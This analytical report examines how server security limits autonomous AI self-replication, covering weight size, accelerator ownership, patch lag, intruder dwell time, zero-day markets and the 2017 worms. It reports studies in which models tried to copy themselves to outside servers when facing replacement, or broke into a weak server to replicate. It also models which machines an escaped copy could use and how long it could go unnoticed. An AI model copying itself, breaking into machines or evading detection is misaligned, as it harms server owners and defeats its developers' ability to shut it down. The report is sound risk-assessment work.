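# How Much Server Security Limits Autonomous AI Replication

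## What replication requires and where server security enters

In autonomous replication, an AI system sets up a working copy of itself on another machine without human help. For a capable model, that machine usually has to be a server with specialised chips. An AI system owns no servers, so it has to gain access to someone else's. How hard that would be is disputed.

One view is that a competent AI system would have plenty of servers to break into, because many run outdated software or have careless settings, and criminals already break into such machines every day. The opposing view is that machines able to run a large model are few and expensive, and their owners keep them busy, so somebody would notice an unauthorized program running on them. The two views could both be right, since the poorly secured servers may well be ones that could never run such a model.

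Replication matters because it makes a model harder to shut down. A developer can switch off a misbehaving model that runs only on the developer's own machines. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) points out that once a system spreads, defenders have to disable every copy. Air and colleagues, who work with the research group Palisade Research, also trace how developers' safety rules have treated this danger. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would trigger a stricter tier of safeguards. It downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from that tier's thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up a release.

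### Ability, tendency and the routes to a machine

An AI system's ability to replicate is separate from its tendency to try. In a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, which Air and colleagues summarise, more than half of the language models tried to replicate when the researchers put them under operational pressure and gave them access to a cluster of machines. Meinke and colleagues found in 2024 that leading models sometimes tried to copy themselves to an outside server after learning that they would be replaced. Researchers staged both situations, so the results don't measure how often models would try in ordinary use. Server security affects only whether an attempt succeeds. Its effect is much the same whether the AI system acted on its own or a criminal launched it as a new kind of computer worm (a program that spreads itself from machine to machine).

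RepliBench, a set of tests that Black and colleagues published in 2025, divides the ability to replicate into obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out of where they are stored, deploying them on a new machine, and persisting there. The weights are the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model, and they must be present wherever the model runs. A working copy also needs software to run the model, instructions for the model, and a "harness", the program through which the model issues commands and reads the results.

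Most of the work of replication is ordinary system administration once a machine is available. When Pan and colleagues gave an open 32-billion-parameter model direct access to the target machine in 2025, it copied itself there in 70% of trials. Gaining access is harder, but in a later study by Air and colleagues, a 27-billion-parameter model broke into a deliberately weak server and copied itself there in a third of the runs in which it did not refuse.

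An AI system could get access to a machine in three ways:

- **Renting.** It opens an account with a cloud company, or persuades a person to open one, and pays.
- **Using an exposed credential.** This is a password, key or token that someone has left where outsiders can read it, for instance in published code. The intruder logs in as the rightful user.
- **Breaking in.** It exploits a flaw in the software or a mistake in the settings.

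Server security governs the third route directly. It also covers much of the second, because the server's owner decides what a stolen key gives access to, how long it stays valid and whether anyone reviews unusual logins. It has almost no bearing on renting, which would remain possible even if server security were flawless, because paying customers are given access. The checks that matter for renting are on identity and payment.

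The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private, so the model would have to get them out of the developer's systems before it could replicate. An open-weight model wouldn't have to do this, because any machine with an internet connection and enough disk space can download its weights from a public site. Open-weight models are slightly weaker than the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from a research group that tracks AI models and hardware, estimates that they have lagged by about four months since January 2026.

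### How much memory a copy needs

The chips in question are accelerators: processors, usually GPUs, with the memory and speed to run large models. Speed determines how fast a copy works. Memory determines whether it runs at all, or at any useful pace, because the weights have to sit in the accelerator's own fast memory while the model produces text. The requirement is roughly

memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

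A parameter is one of a model's learned numbers. It takes two bytes when stored in 16 bits, one byte in 8 bits, and half a byte in 4 bits. A billion parameters at one byte each take one gigabyte (GB). Using fewer bits saves memory but somewhat reduces the model's quality.

The table works this out for three model sizes. The first two match models in the Palisade tests. The five trillion in the last row is an assumption, because leading developers generally do not publish the sizes of their closed models. The numbers in brackets are counts of accelerators with 80 GB of memory each, a common size in data centres.

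| Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion | 54 GB (1) | 27 GB (1) | 13.5 GB (1) |
| 122 billion | 244 GB (4) | 122 GB (2) | 61 GB (1) |
| 5 trillion | 10,000 GB (125) | 5,000 GB (63) | 2,500 GB (32) |

These are minimums. A running model also needs memory for the text it is working on, and an agent that reads long logs and command outputs needs a lot of it. The hardware that Air and colleagues used is consistent with these figures. Their 27-billion-parameter model ran on one 80 GB accelerator, and their 122-billion-parameter model ran on two. Two accelerators hold 160 GB, too little for the 16-bit version of the larger model, so it almost certainly ran at 8 bits or fewer. The larger model is also a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its parameters (about 10 billion here) for any given word. This makes it faster but does not reduce the memory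 it needs, because the next word may use different parameters.

The three models in the table would require an intruder to take over very different hardware. The smallest fits on one data-centre chip, or at 4 bits on a high-end gaming card. The 122-billion-parameter model needs a modest server. For the five-trillion-parameter model, even at 4 bits, the intruder would have to take over a working cluster of at least four servers, each with eight 80 GB accelerators, and hold them all at once with a fast enough network between them. Newer accelerators have more than twice as much memory, so fewer would be needed, but they are still in expensive machines that someone bought for a purpose.

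Size also affects how visible the copying is. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, 54 GB takes about seven minutes to transfer and 5,000 GB takes about eleven hours.

Models of a given ability keep getting smaller, so more machines have enough memory to run them. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) examined benchmark results for more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed for an average score of 35% had fallen about tenfold in a year. That is a modest score (the best model on the list reached 52%), and Puri concedes that developers may have tuned some models to the tests. School-like test questions are also a poor measure of whether a model can break into a server and set up a copy there. Still, the trend supports the view that many machines will be usable. Storing each parameter in fewer bits will contribute less to the trend from now on. According to Epoch AI's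 *What you need to know about AI chips*, common number formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, with little or no room left, so further savings must come mainly from models with fewer parameters.

### Who holds the accelerators

Researchers usually count accelerators in "H100-equivalents", after Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that roughly 12 to 16 million of these were operating. The unit measures arithmetic speed and ignores memory, so these totals show the scale of the supply but not how many machines could hold a particular model.

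Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google alone held about a quarter, and Chinese companies held just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. Everyone other than the five companies and the Chinese firms therefore held a little under a quarter of the total, or close to five million H100-equivalents.

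That remainder is probably the part of the supply that matters most here, but it is also the least well mapped, and Epoch AI has no full breakdown of it. The most important group is probably the "neoclouds", newer and smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI. CoreWeave is the largest, and there are dozens of others. The remainder also includes government-backed projects outside the United States, businesses that buy their own chips for control or privacy, and research laboratories. A few owners are very large, such as the AI developer xAI, which had around 550,000 H100-equivalents in two Memphis data centres at the end of 2025.

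Universities hold a small and shrinking share of AI computing capacity. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) studied some 500 large systems and found that companies' share of total performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the combined share of governments and academia fell below 20%. Their data cover only 10–20% of world capacity and include only systems with at least 1% of the leading system's performance. In March 2025 the leading system had 200,000 chips, so the cut-off was around 2,000 chips of the same kind. Statistics that track competition between large developers therefore leave out many of the machines most relevant to replication. A university cluster of 300 accelerators and a start-up's single server both fall below the cut-off, but either could hold copies of a 27-billion-parameter model.

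Most of the chips are also outside the giant sites. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported from Epoch AI's data that more than 60 very large AI data centres, running or under construction in July 2026, amounted to about 12 million H100-equivalents, some 27% of deployed computing power. The share elsewhere is therefore nearly three quarters, and if anything higher, because the 12 million includes unfinished sites.

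Sceptics argue that a replicating model would probably be noticed because the chips it needs are expensive and scarce. Epoch AI notes that an H100 cost $34,000 at its release, which puts the chips in an eight-accelerator server at about $270,000. It estimates that rental prices for such chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. People who own or rent something that expensive tend to check what it is doing, and an unauthorised model that fills the memory will make their own jobs slow down or crash. The argument is good for a chip in constant commercial use, but weaker for a research cluster that stands idle between deadlines or a rented server that a start-up has forgotten to cancel.

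### The layers of a server's defences

A server's security posture is the overall state of its defences. Each layer of defence obstructs a different part of replication.

The first defense is patching, which means installing the fixes that software makers release for flaws they learn about. The time between a fix's release and its installation on a given machine is the patch lag. During this lag, the flaw is public and the machine remains vulnerable to it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of known exploited vulnerabilities, which are published flaws that attackers are confirmed to have used. Patching does not protect against a zero-day, a flaw that has no fix because the software's maker does not yet know about it.

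Configuration and access rules determine what an outsider can reach and what a given login is allowed to do. An outsider can still get into a fully patched server if its control panel is exposed to the internet without a password. Strict access rules can make a stolen key nearly useless, for example by letting it read only one folder.

Isolation is the set of barriers that keep a program or customer from reaching the rest of a system. An intruder who takes over a web application in a well-isolated compartment may find no accelerator there and no path to one. Outbound controls limit which outside machines a server can contact and what it can send them. They get less attention than defenses against break-ins, but they matter a lot for replication because a new copy must download many gigabytes of weights and later reach other machines. Both are hard to do from a server that can contact only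 a short list of approved addresses.

Monitoring and response are the defenses that remain after the other layers have failed. Dwell time is how long an intruder is present before anyone detects it. A thief copying a database needs access only until the copy is finished, but a replicated model has to stay for as long as it runs. It uses power and memory throughout, which gives defenders more to notice if they are monitoring.

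Responsibility for these layers depends on who runs the machine. Cloud companies divide it with their customers under an arrangement called the shared responsibility model. The provider secures the buildings, the hardware, the network and the software that splits one physical machine among several customers. A customer who rents a plain virtual server updates its operating system, secures the applications, manages passwords and decides which connections to allow. With a managed service, where the customer supplies only data or a model, the provider takes over more of that work. A university or company with its own servers has to do all of it.

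The ownership figures are therefore weaker evidence about security than they seem. Epoch AI credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, even when an outside customer controls what runs on them. However well Google or Amazon guards a data centre, a customer can still publish a key by mistake. The cloud provider does see the bill and the traffic, though, and can suspend the account, while a neglected university server may have nobody else monitoring it.

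### Two relations for judging the evidence

Evidence on this subject comes in pieces: a survey of unpatched servers, a laboratory test, a report on one intrusion. Two simple relations help to place each piece. The first estimates the supply of machines:

usable machines ≈ machines with enough memory × share reachable × share enterable × share unwatched for long enough

"Reachable" means that the system can contact the machine, either from the internet or from a machine it already holds. "Enterable" means that the system can get in through a flaw, a mistake in the settings or a key. "Long enough" means the time a copy needs to start up and do something, such as make another copy. Much of the dispute over replication is about which factor matters most. People who point to the internet's weak servers focus on the enterable share, while their opponents focus on how many machines have enough memory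 and what share nobody watches.

The product is only a first estimate, because the shares are correlated. In an invented example, one million machines have enough memory, and a tenth are reachable, a tenth enterable and a tenth unwatched. Multiplying these shares gives 1,000 usable machines. But an owner who never installs updates probably never reads the logs either. If a fifth of the reachable machines are enterable, and half of those are unwatched, the answer is 10,000. Correlation can also reduce the number. Surveys of patching mostly describe servers in general, and a machine with $270,000 worth of chips may get better care than the average web server. Applying the general rate to such machines would then overstate the supply.

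The second relation concerns growth. One completed step, in which a copy on one machine sets up a copy on the next, is a hop. A population of copies grows only if each copy makes more than one new copy before someone removes it:

new copies per copy = average time before removal ÷ average time to make one new copy

Epidemiologists use the same quantity for infections. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each copy makes one new copy every five days. If removal takes ten days on average, each copy leaves 2 successors, and a hundred copies become 3,200 after five generations. If removal takes four days on average, each copy leaves 0.8 successors, and the hundred fall to 33 in the same five generations. If removals happen at random around those averages, the growing population doubles about every seven days and the shrinking one halves about every fourteen.

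Defenders can lower the ratio by patching and restricting access, which lengthen the time a copy needs to find its next machine, or by monitoring, which shortens its stay. Doubling the search time has the same effect on the ratio as halving the stay. The ratio will change as the population grows, because the easiest targets go first and each new machine takes longer to find. Defenders can also remove many copies at once, because discovering a flaw exposes every copy that entered through it, and a cloud company that finds one copy can search every customer's machines for the same traces.

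A ratio below one does not make the first few copies harmless, since even a single copy on an unwatched machine is outside its developer's control. The formula also needs the mean stay, which can differ greatly from the typical stay. Suppose defenders remove nine copies in ten after two days, but the tenth lasts sixty days. Most copies are removed before they make a successor, but the mean stay is 7.8 days. At one new copy every five days, that gives about 1.6 successors per copy, so the population grows. Security companies often report the median dwell time, which would be two days here and would not reflect the neglected machines that sustain the growth.

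## How long known flaws stay open and intruders stay unnoticed

Every year, security companies measure patch lag, which affects how many machines an AI system could enter, and dwell time, which affects how long a copy would last on them. None of these companies collects this data to study replication, and most of the machines covered are ordinary office computers and servers.

The broadest survey is Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (DBIR), which pools cases from police forces, forensic firms, insurers and others. It covers 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025 and includes more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries. According to the *2026 DBIR Executive Summary*, attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw in 31% of the breaches and by using stolen credentials in 13%. Flaws accounted for 20% the year before. In education, which matters here because some universities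 own accelerators, the figures were 34% for flaws and 8% for credentials.

These percentages cover only cases in which an outsider obtained data, which is how Verizon defines a breach, so they exclude intruders who used a server's processors and took nothing. Patching also would not address most of the break-ins. Tod Beardsley (2026), a former CISA section chief who now works for the security company runZero, points out that 69% of them began with something other than a software flaw.

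### A 43-day median and a 26% completion rate

The DBIR also draws on patching records from more than 13,000 organisations. This analysis covers only CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, which has about 1,500 of the more than 300,000 published flaws. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* (2026) reports that the median organisation had 16 of them to fix in 2025, up from 11 in 2024. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

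The 26% and the 43-day median seem to conflict. If organisations had fixed half of all flaws within 43 days, at least 50% should have been fixed by the end of the year. The median probably covers only the flaws that organisations finished fixing. *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026), by Qualys, which sells vulnerability scanning and supplied Verizon with data, warns that measures of closing time leave out flaws that were never fixed.

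Suppose there are 100 cases, each consisting of one flaw in one organisation. The organisation fully fixes the flaw in 26 of them, 13 within 43 days and 13 later. The other 74 are not fully fixed when the count stops, though some of those will be recent flaws that the owner is still working on.

A full fix means that the organisation has updated every affected machine, so one that updates 990 machines out of 1,000 has not finished. Qualys instead counts "instances", each of which is one flaw on one machine, and owners had closed 91% of these by the end of the same period. Both results can be true. If every machine had an independent 91% chance of being fixed, an organisation with 14 affected machines would fix all of them only about 27% of the time (0.91¹⁴ ≈ 0.27). Real fixes are not independent, because owners often update machines in batches, but an organisation that fixes most of its machines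 will still often miss a few.

Someone trying to get into a particular organisation needs only one missed machine, so the 26% is more relevant in that case. Estimating how many machines a replicating model could enter directly requires the share of machines that are open, and the count of instances is closer to that.

### The share still open after a week, a month and a year

A survival curve, a tool from medical statistics, avoids the problem with medians because it tracks every case from the start, fixed or not, and shows the share still open at each date. Qualys published one based on about a billion records from four years. The table measures time from the day CISA adds a flaw to its list.

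| Days since listing | Still open, Nov 2023–Oct 2024 | Still open, Nov 2024–Oct 2025 | Open instances, latest year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 60.0% | 68.1% | 359 million |
| 28 | 27.0% | 35.0% | 184 million |
| 91 | 14.6% | 20.6% | 108 million |
| 182 | 9.2% | 13.4% | 71 million |
| 364 | 5.1% | 9.0% | 47 million |

In the latest year, about a third of the instances were still open after four weeks and one in eleven after a year. The one-year figures probably understate slightly how many stay open, because Qualys had less time to track flaws that CISA listed late in the period.

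The pace of fixing slows sharply. Between day 7 and day 28, the share of flaws still open fell by almost half, a rate of halving about every 22 days. Between day 280 and day 364, it fell only from 9.7% to 9.0%, and at that pace halving would take more than two years. By then, most of the remaining machines have some lasting obstacle to being fixed. Qualys lists unclear ownership, old architecture, limits on downtime and a lack of automated updates. An intruder looking for a machine that will still be vulnerable next month would have the best chance with these.

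The curve got worse even though owners did not slow down. The median time from detecting a flaw to closing it was nine days in both years, and the average fell from 32 days to 24. Those figures leave out the 47 million instances that nobody closed. Over the same year, the number of instances grew from 296 million to 527 million. Some of that growth came from scanning more organisations, but Qualys attributes most of it to more open flaws per organisation.

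Abbasi (2026), who heads threat research at Qualys, concludes in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that no extra staff or tools could close the gap as long as people have to approve and schedule each fix. Verizon suggests that the data may show a "speed of light" for patching, a limit on how fast organisations can go, since even at their best they fix only 30–40% of instances in the first week after detection. Qualys sells automated patching, so the conclusion suits its business, but the first-week figure has barely changed in four years. CISA is now asking US federal agencies to patch much faster. According to runZero, its directive BOD 26-04 introduces three-day remediation as part of a risk-based scheme.

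Flaws on servers stay open longer than the curve suggests, because the curve also includes laptops and desktops. Qualys looked separately at 52 flaws for which it knew when attacks began. On employees' computers, where automatic updates are common, the median time to close a flaw was under 14 days. It was 125 days for a flaw in Oracle's WebLogic, which runs business applications, and 232 days for one in Cisco's network equipment software. Qualys attributes the delay to manual updates and the difficulty of taking such systems offline. The operator of an accelerator cluster would have a similar reason to wait, since a restart can interrupt a job that has been running for days.

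Tenable, another scanning company that contributed data, sorted the flaws by product type in *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). Development tools had the highest share of unfixed machines, followed by virtualisation software, which divides one physical computer into several virtual ones. The share was above 50% in nearly every category. Both product types matter for replication because development tools often hold keys to other systems, and virtualisation software is part of the isolation between programs or customers.

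Even a well-kept server is vulnerable some of the time, because new flaws keep appearing. Suppose that CISA lists four flaws a year that affect a particular server, and that the owner fixes each one 13 days after its listing, which is the median for the instances that owners closed. The server would be vulnerable for up to 52 days a year, or 14% of the time. An AI system that could wait would have several chances to break in.

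### Attacks that begin before the fix

Patching can't stop attacks that happen before a fix is released. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) of Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins, writes that the mean time to exploit a flaw fell to an estimated −7 days in 2025. This means that attackers first used a flaw an average of one week before its fix came out. Qualys put the 2024 figure at −1 day.

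A few extreme cases can produce an average like this. Among Qualys' 52 flaws, attackers used one Windows flaw 182 days before its disclosure, but first used the WebLogic flaw 71 days after its disclosure. They used 26 of the 52 before disclosure, three on the day itself and 23 later. Qualys concedes that this set probably leans towards famous flaws. *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Munera, 2026) reports that in the wider DBIR data, attackers struck before disclosure in 29% of the known exploited vulnerabilities of 2025. In most of these cases, then, there was no known attack before the flaw became public, and a fast enough owner could have fixed it before attackers used it.

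For about 46 of Qualys' 52 flaws (88%), the average organisation took longer to install the fix than attackers took to start using the flaw. Even excluding the 29 flaws that attackers had used by the day of disclosure, the average organisation was too late for about 17 of the remaining 23.

When use comes before disclosure, the exposure has two parts:

total exposure = days of use before disclosure + days from disclosure to installation

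Patching faster shortens only the exposure that comes after a flaw is disclosed. Attackers used a flaw in WinRAR, a file-compression program, for 110 days before its disclosure, and the average organisation then took 137 days to deal with it, so it was exposed for 247 days in total. Installing the fix on the day of disclosure would have avoided only 55% of that exposure.

Most of the exposure to a flaw can come after its disclosure, even when attackers began using it weeks earlier. Qualys calculated this for Follina, a flaw in a Microsoft support tool that attackers used for 30 days before it became public. The average affected organisation had about 400 vulnerable machines and accumulated about 33,000 machine-days of exposure. About 36% of that came before disclosure, 19% in the next 23 days and 44% after that. Government-linked groups used Follina early on and ransomware gangs took it up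 later, so an owner who patched late still kept out some of the later attackers.

Attackers lose interest in old flaws. Munera, citing the DBIR, reports that the chance of renewed exploitation drops by about half at 30 days, again at 90 days and again at around nine months. After a year, it is about the same as for a flaw that nobody has ever exploited. This makes the 9% of instances still open after a year less alarming for defenders worried about criminals.

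Human attackers presumably drop old flaws because their time is better spent elsewhere, but an automated system could keep trying them with little effort, so this pattern is less reassuring about AI. An AI system could also exploit flaws sooner after they are published. Verizon's press release *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) says that AI is cutting the time attackers need to exploit known flaws from months to hours. Verizon's breach data end in October 2025, and Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that they predate the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research.

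Intruders can use a flaw months after it has been fixed or soon after it becomes public. The worms of 2017 spread through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed months earlier, while the kernel flaw involved in the 2026 incident inside OpenAI had only recently become public.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. The median dwell time, which is how long an intruder goes undetected, was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. It has still fallen sharply since 2015, when it was 146 days according to the security news site Fixed Intel.

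Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of the 2025 cases. An outsider, such as the police or another company, told them in 34%, and the attackers announced themselves in 14%. The median dwell time was nine days when the victim found the intruder and 25 days when an outsider did. Better monitoring probably explains part of this gap, but some of it may arise because clumsy intruders are easier for victims to spot.

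The difference between a nine-day and a 25-day stay could determine whether a replicating model's numbers grow. If the average stay were nine days, each copy would have to make a new one at least every nine days to keep the total from falling. If it were 25 days, each copy would have almost three times as long. The true averages are probably higher than these medians.

The overall median may also underestimate how long an intruder that wants to stay hidden would go unnoticed. A ransomware gang has to reveal itself to get paid, and the attacker informed the victim in 44% of ransomware cases. A self-copying model would have no such reason to reveal itself. The median was 122 days in cases of espionage and cases involving North Korean IT workers who had taken jobs under false identities. Intrusions with BRICKSTORM, a hidden-access program, lasted 393 days on average. Many companies keep their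 logs for only 90 days, so by the time they found BRICKSTORM they could no longer tell how the intruder had got in.

Those very long stays are a poor guide to how long a model could hide. According to Kutscher, the spies put BRICKSTORM on network appliances that have little storage and cannot run the usual detection software. Such a device can't store or run a 54 GB model. A copy would need a machine with accelerators, and an owner who was monitoring that machine would have far more to notice than the owner of a compromised router.

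Defenders also have to detect a copy quickly to stop it from spreading. Mandiant found that when one criminal group breaks in and passes the access to another, the median delay fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. An AI system would not need to hand over access to anyone, and copying a small model takes only minutes on a fast connection. A security team that responds within nine days may remove the copy, but usually too late to stop it from making another.

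Detection still matters a great deal where patching has failed. It can expose an intruder a patch would not have stopped, such as one who used an unknown flaw or a stolen key, as well as one who arrived before the fix. Installing a patch closes the way in but does not remove anyone already inside, and Kutscher notes that BRICKSTORM routinely survives restarts and standard clean-up. When attacks begin a week before the fix, a machine that a scanner marks as patched may already have an intruder on it.

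Patching also depends on detection. CISA can list a flaw only after somebody notices an attack that used it, and many organisations don't treat a fix as urgent until the flaw is listed. Abbasi describes a minority that act earlier. In the latest year, they closed 64 million instances before CISA listed the flaws, which was 12% of the total.

### Which machines the figures describe

All of these samples leave out the most neglected systems. The scanning data comes from organisations that pay to look for flaws, and it covers only the servers they have set up to be scanned. Flaws that are never fixed also have no closing time. Mandiant's dwell times come only from intrusions that somebody discovered and hired investigators to examine, so they exclude intruders who were never found. Patching and detection are therefore probably worse on neglected machines than in the published figures.

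Other features of the data make the supply of usable machines look larger than it is. The 47 million instances still open after a year are spread over fewer machines, because a server with ten open flaws counts ten times. An attacker may also be unable to exploit an open flaw because a firewall blocks the route to it or the vulnerable feature is switched off. Qualys found that only 357 of the 48,172 flaws published in 2025 were remotely exploitable, had working attack code and were in use by attackers.

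The biggest gap in these sources is that none reports separately on machines with accelerators, which must be a tiny part of a sample made up of office laptops and general-purpose servers. They also don't separate large cloud companies, which have specialist staff and highly automated patching, from small customers, who may have nobody assigned to update a rented machine.

Verizon has figures on the customers' side, from the cloud accounts of companies that supply other businesses. Only 23% of these suppliers had fully corrected missing or badly configured multi-factor authentication (MFA), the extra login check that makes a stolen password much less useful. Half of the individual MFA problems were gone within a month, but it took almost eight months for half of the problems with weak passwords and excessive permissions to be fixed.

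People who think replication would be easy can argue that averages hardly matter, because an intruder needs only the worst-kept machines. A rough calculation shows why this argument is serious. Epoch AI's estimates imply that close to five million H100-equivalents belong to owners other than the five largest American ones and the Chinese companies. That would be about 600,000 servers with eight each. If 9% of them had a known exploited flaw left open for a year, and an intruder could reach and exploit 1% of those from the internet, more than 500 servers would be available, and one would be enough for a first copy of a small model.

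The weak point in this calculation is the 9%, which comes from machines of every kind. Old architecture is one of the main reasons a flaw stays open for a year, and old machines rarely contain accelerators with 80 GB of memory, so the worst-maintained machines may mostly be ones that could not run the model. But Qualys also lists unclear ownership and reluctance to accept downtime, which could easily apply to a research cluster that several groups share. Without a survey of accelerator servers, nobody can say whether the right figure is close to 9% or far below it.

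A neglected machine without accelerators could still be useful to an intruder if it shares a network with one that has them. Three quarters of the known exploited flaws in Verizon's sample were not fully fixed, so many organisations with a well-kept cluster probably have a vulnerable machine elsewhere. The risk to the cluster depends on isolation and access rules, which patching surveys do not measure.

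## The price of unknown flaws and the worms of 2017

To break in with a zero-day, an AI system would have to find one itself or get one from someone else. Zero-days are bought and sold, and their prices are one of the few public signs of how hard they are to find.

Buyers mostly pay for exploits, working code that uses one or more flaws, rather than for the flaws alone. A "chain" combines several exploits, for example one that gets code running on a device and another that gets that code out of its restricted compartment. In *What Is a Bug Worth?*, Ellis (2026) blames most of the confusion about prices on people who treat the flaw, the chain and the resulting access as one product.

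### The buyers and their price lists

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes several markets for software flaws and exploits. Software makers pay "bug bounties" to researchers who report flaws, then fix the flaws. Brokers such as Zerodium and Crowdfense buy exploits and keep them secret so their customers can use them. According to 9to5Mac, those customers are usually government agencies or contractors. Surveillance companies such as NSO Group build exploits into spyware and charge states roughly $100,000 to $800,000 for each infected device.

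The top offers for exploits have risen since 2015, when Zerodium's first public list went up to $500,000, according to SecurityWeek's *Zerodium Publishes Prices for Zero-Day Exploits*. In January 2019, Zerodium raised its offer from $1.5 million to $2 million for taking over an iPhone without any action by the user, according to Schneier on Security's *Prices for Zero-Day Exploits Are Rising*. Crowdfense offered up to $3 million for a phone exploit chain in 2019 and up to $9 million in 2024, according to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*, and Halstead and Righetti still gave $9 million as its highest offer in 2026. Newer lists don't always offer more. In 2025, the broker Advanced Security Solutions offered up to $2 million for exploits against the messaging app Telegram, half of Crowdfense's maximum for such exploits, according to Red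 Hot Cyber.

These are maximum offers, and few sales become public. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) ranks well-known prices by the quality of the evidence and puts brokers' lists near the bottom. A better-documented price is the $900,000 that the company Azimuth received for getting into the iPhone of an attacker in San Bernardino. Operation Zero, a broker with customers in Russia and the Middle East, offered $20 million for phone exploits in 2023, but CPO Magazine suggests that it may never have meant to pay close to that much. Operation Zero's chief executive told reporters that rivals were probably paying more than their outdated lists showed, according to SecurityWeek. Some offers deserve no weight, such as the million-dollar payouts advertised by a firm that Krebs on Security's *Felons, Fraudsters Flog Offensive Cybersecurity Startup* (2026)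 found was run by two convicted felons with a history of fake intelligence companies.

### What a high price is evidence of

Strong defences make working exploits for a product scarce, which raises their price. Respondents to a survey by Halstead and Righetti estimated that the world has 10,000 to 100,000 skilled lone hackers. Halstead and Righetti argue that if these people could produce the most powerful exploits, they would flood the market and the price would collapse, but it has risen.

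Rising demand would also push prices up, and experts disagree about whether demand or scarcity matters more. In Dark Reading's *Bug Bounty Awards Climb as Software Security Improves*, Brian Gorenc of the security company Trend Micro points to governments and other rich buyers, while Dmitri Alperovitch attributes the high price of iPhone exploits to how few exist. Knowing what exploits cost to make would help settle this, but little information is public. Halstead and Righetti estimate that one exploit, EternalBlue, cost between $182,000 and $910,000 to make in 2012 dollars, based on a report that analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) spent nearly a year on it. They think it would sell for about $10 million today. Failed attempts and tougher software could explain part of that gap, but much of it may come from what governments are willing to pay.

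Exploit prices are an especially poor guide to how secure servers are, because governments want to read people's messages and so pay most for phone exploits. In 2017 Zerodium offered $1.5 million for an iPhone exploit and $300,000 for one against the network services of Windows 10, but that doesn't mean Windows was five times easier to break into (Security Affairs, *Zerodium payouts for Messaging, Email App Exploits are $500,000*).

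Contest prizes cover servers better. At Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, researchers demonstrated new exploits for prize money, and the products' makers then received the details. A three-flaw chain that took full control of Microsoft's Exchange mail server earned $200,000, according to VPNCentral's *Microsoft Exchange, Windows 11, and Cursor zero-days hit Pwn2Own Berlin Day 2*. A flaw that let an ordinary user of Red Hat's Linux become its administrator earned $10,000. Tech Jacks Solutions puts the total at 47 zero-days for $1,298,250, an average of about $27,600. Researchers also exploited VMware's virtualisation software and Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which gives isolated programs access to GPUs. Entrants also compete for reputation, so a secret buyer might have to pay more. Still, the prizes suggest that flaws in the software around accelerators are much cheaper than the phone lists imply.

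A spy agency may pay millions for an exploit to read one diplomat's phone, but an exploit that works on many machines can cost little per machine. About 400 million computers were vulnerable to EternalBlue before Microsoft fixed the flaw, so at $10 million it would have cost 2.5 cents per computer. A $200,000 exploit that worked on only 1,000 accelerator servers would cost $200 per server, while the chips alone in each server might cost $270,000. Buyers hold back from using an exploit widely because wide use gets it noticed, and the software's maker then fixes the flaw. A replicating model that used one zero-day everywhere would run the same risk.

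### Ninety zero-days caught in use

Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025. Their team at Google counted 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023, and they think the number is levelling off. About half of the 2025 flaws were in products for businesses, according to SecurityWeek's *Google*. Google named a likely culprit for 42 of the 90, and surveillance companies accounted for 18 of those, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*.

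Ninety zero-days is a tiny share of the flaws published that year, but the count includes only those that somebody caught. The NSA used EternalBlue for at least five years before the public heard of it. The most powerful exploits are much rarer in the record. In an analysis they call preliminary, Halstead and Righetti used an AI model to sort Google's database and found about four between 2020 and 2024, then about five in 2025 alone. The United States and its allies, surveillance companies and one prize-winning researcher developed them, which fits the idea that ordinary criminals can't make such exploits. All of these counts end before AI became much better at developing exploits in 2026.

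### From a leaked exploit to two worms

EternalBlue attacked the file-sharing service in older versions of Windows. It needed no action by the user and gave the intruder complete control. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole it along with other NSA tools. In 2016 the group tried to auction its collection for $560 million, without mentioning EternalBlue. It received bids of about $1,000, because bidders could not tell what they would get, or if they would get anything.

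The NSA warned Microsoft about the flaw early in 2017, and Microsoft released a fix on 14 March. On 14 April the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue for free. North Korean hackers launched the WannaCry worm on 12 May, 28 days after the leak and 59 days after the fix. Russian hackers launched NotPetya on 27 June, 74 days after the leak and 105 days after the fix.

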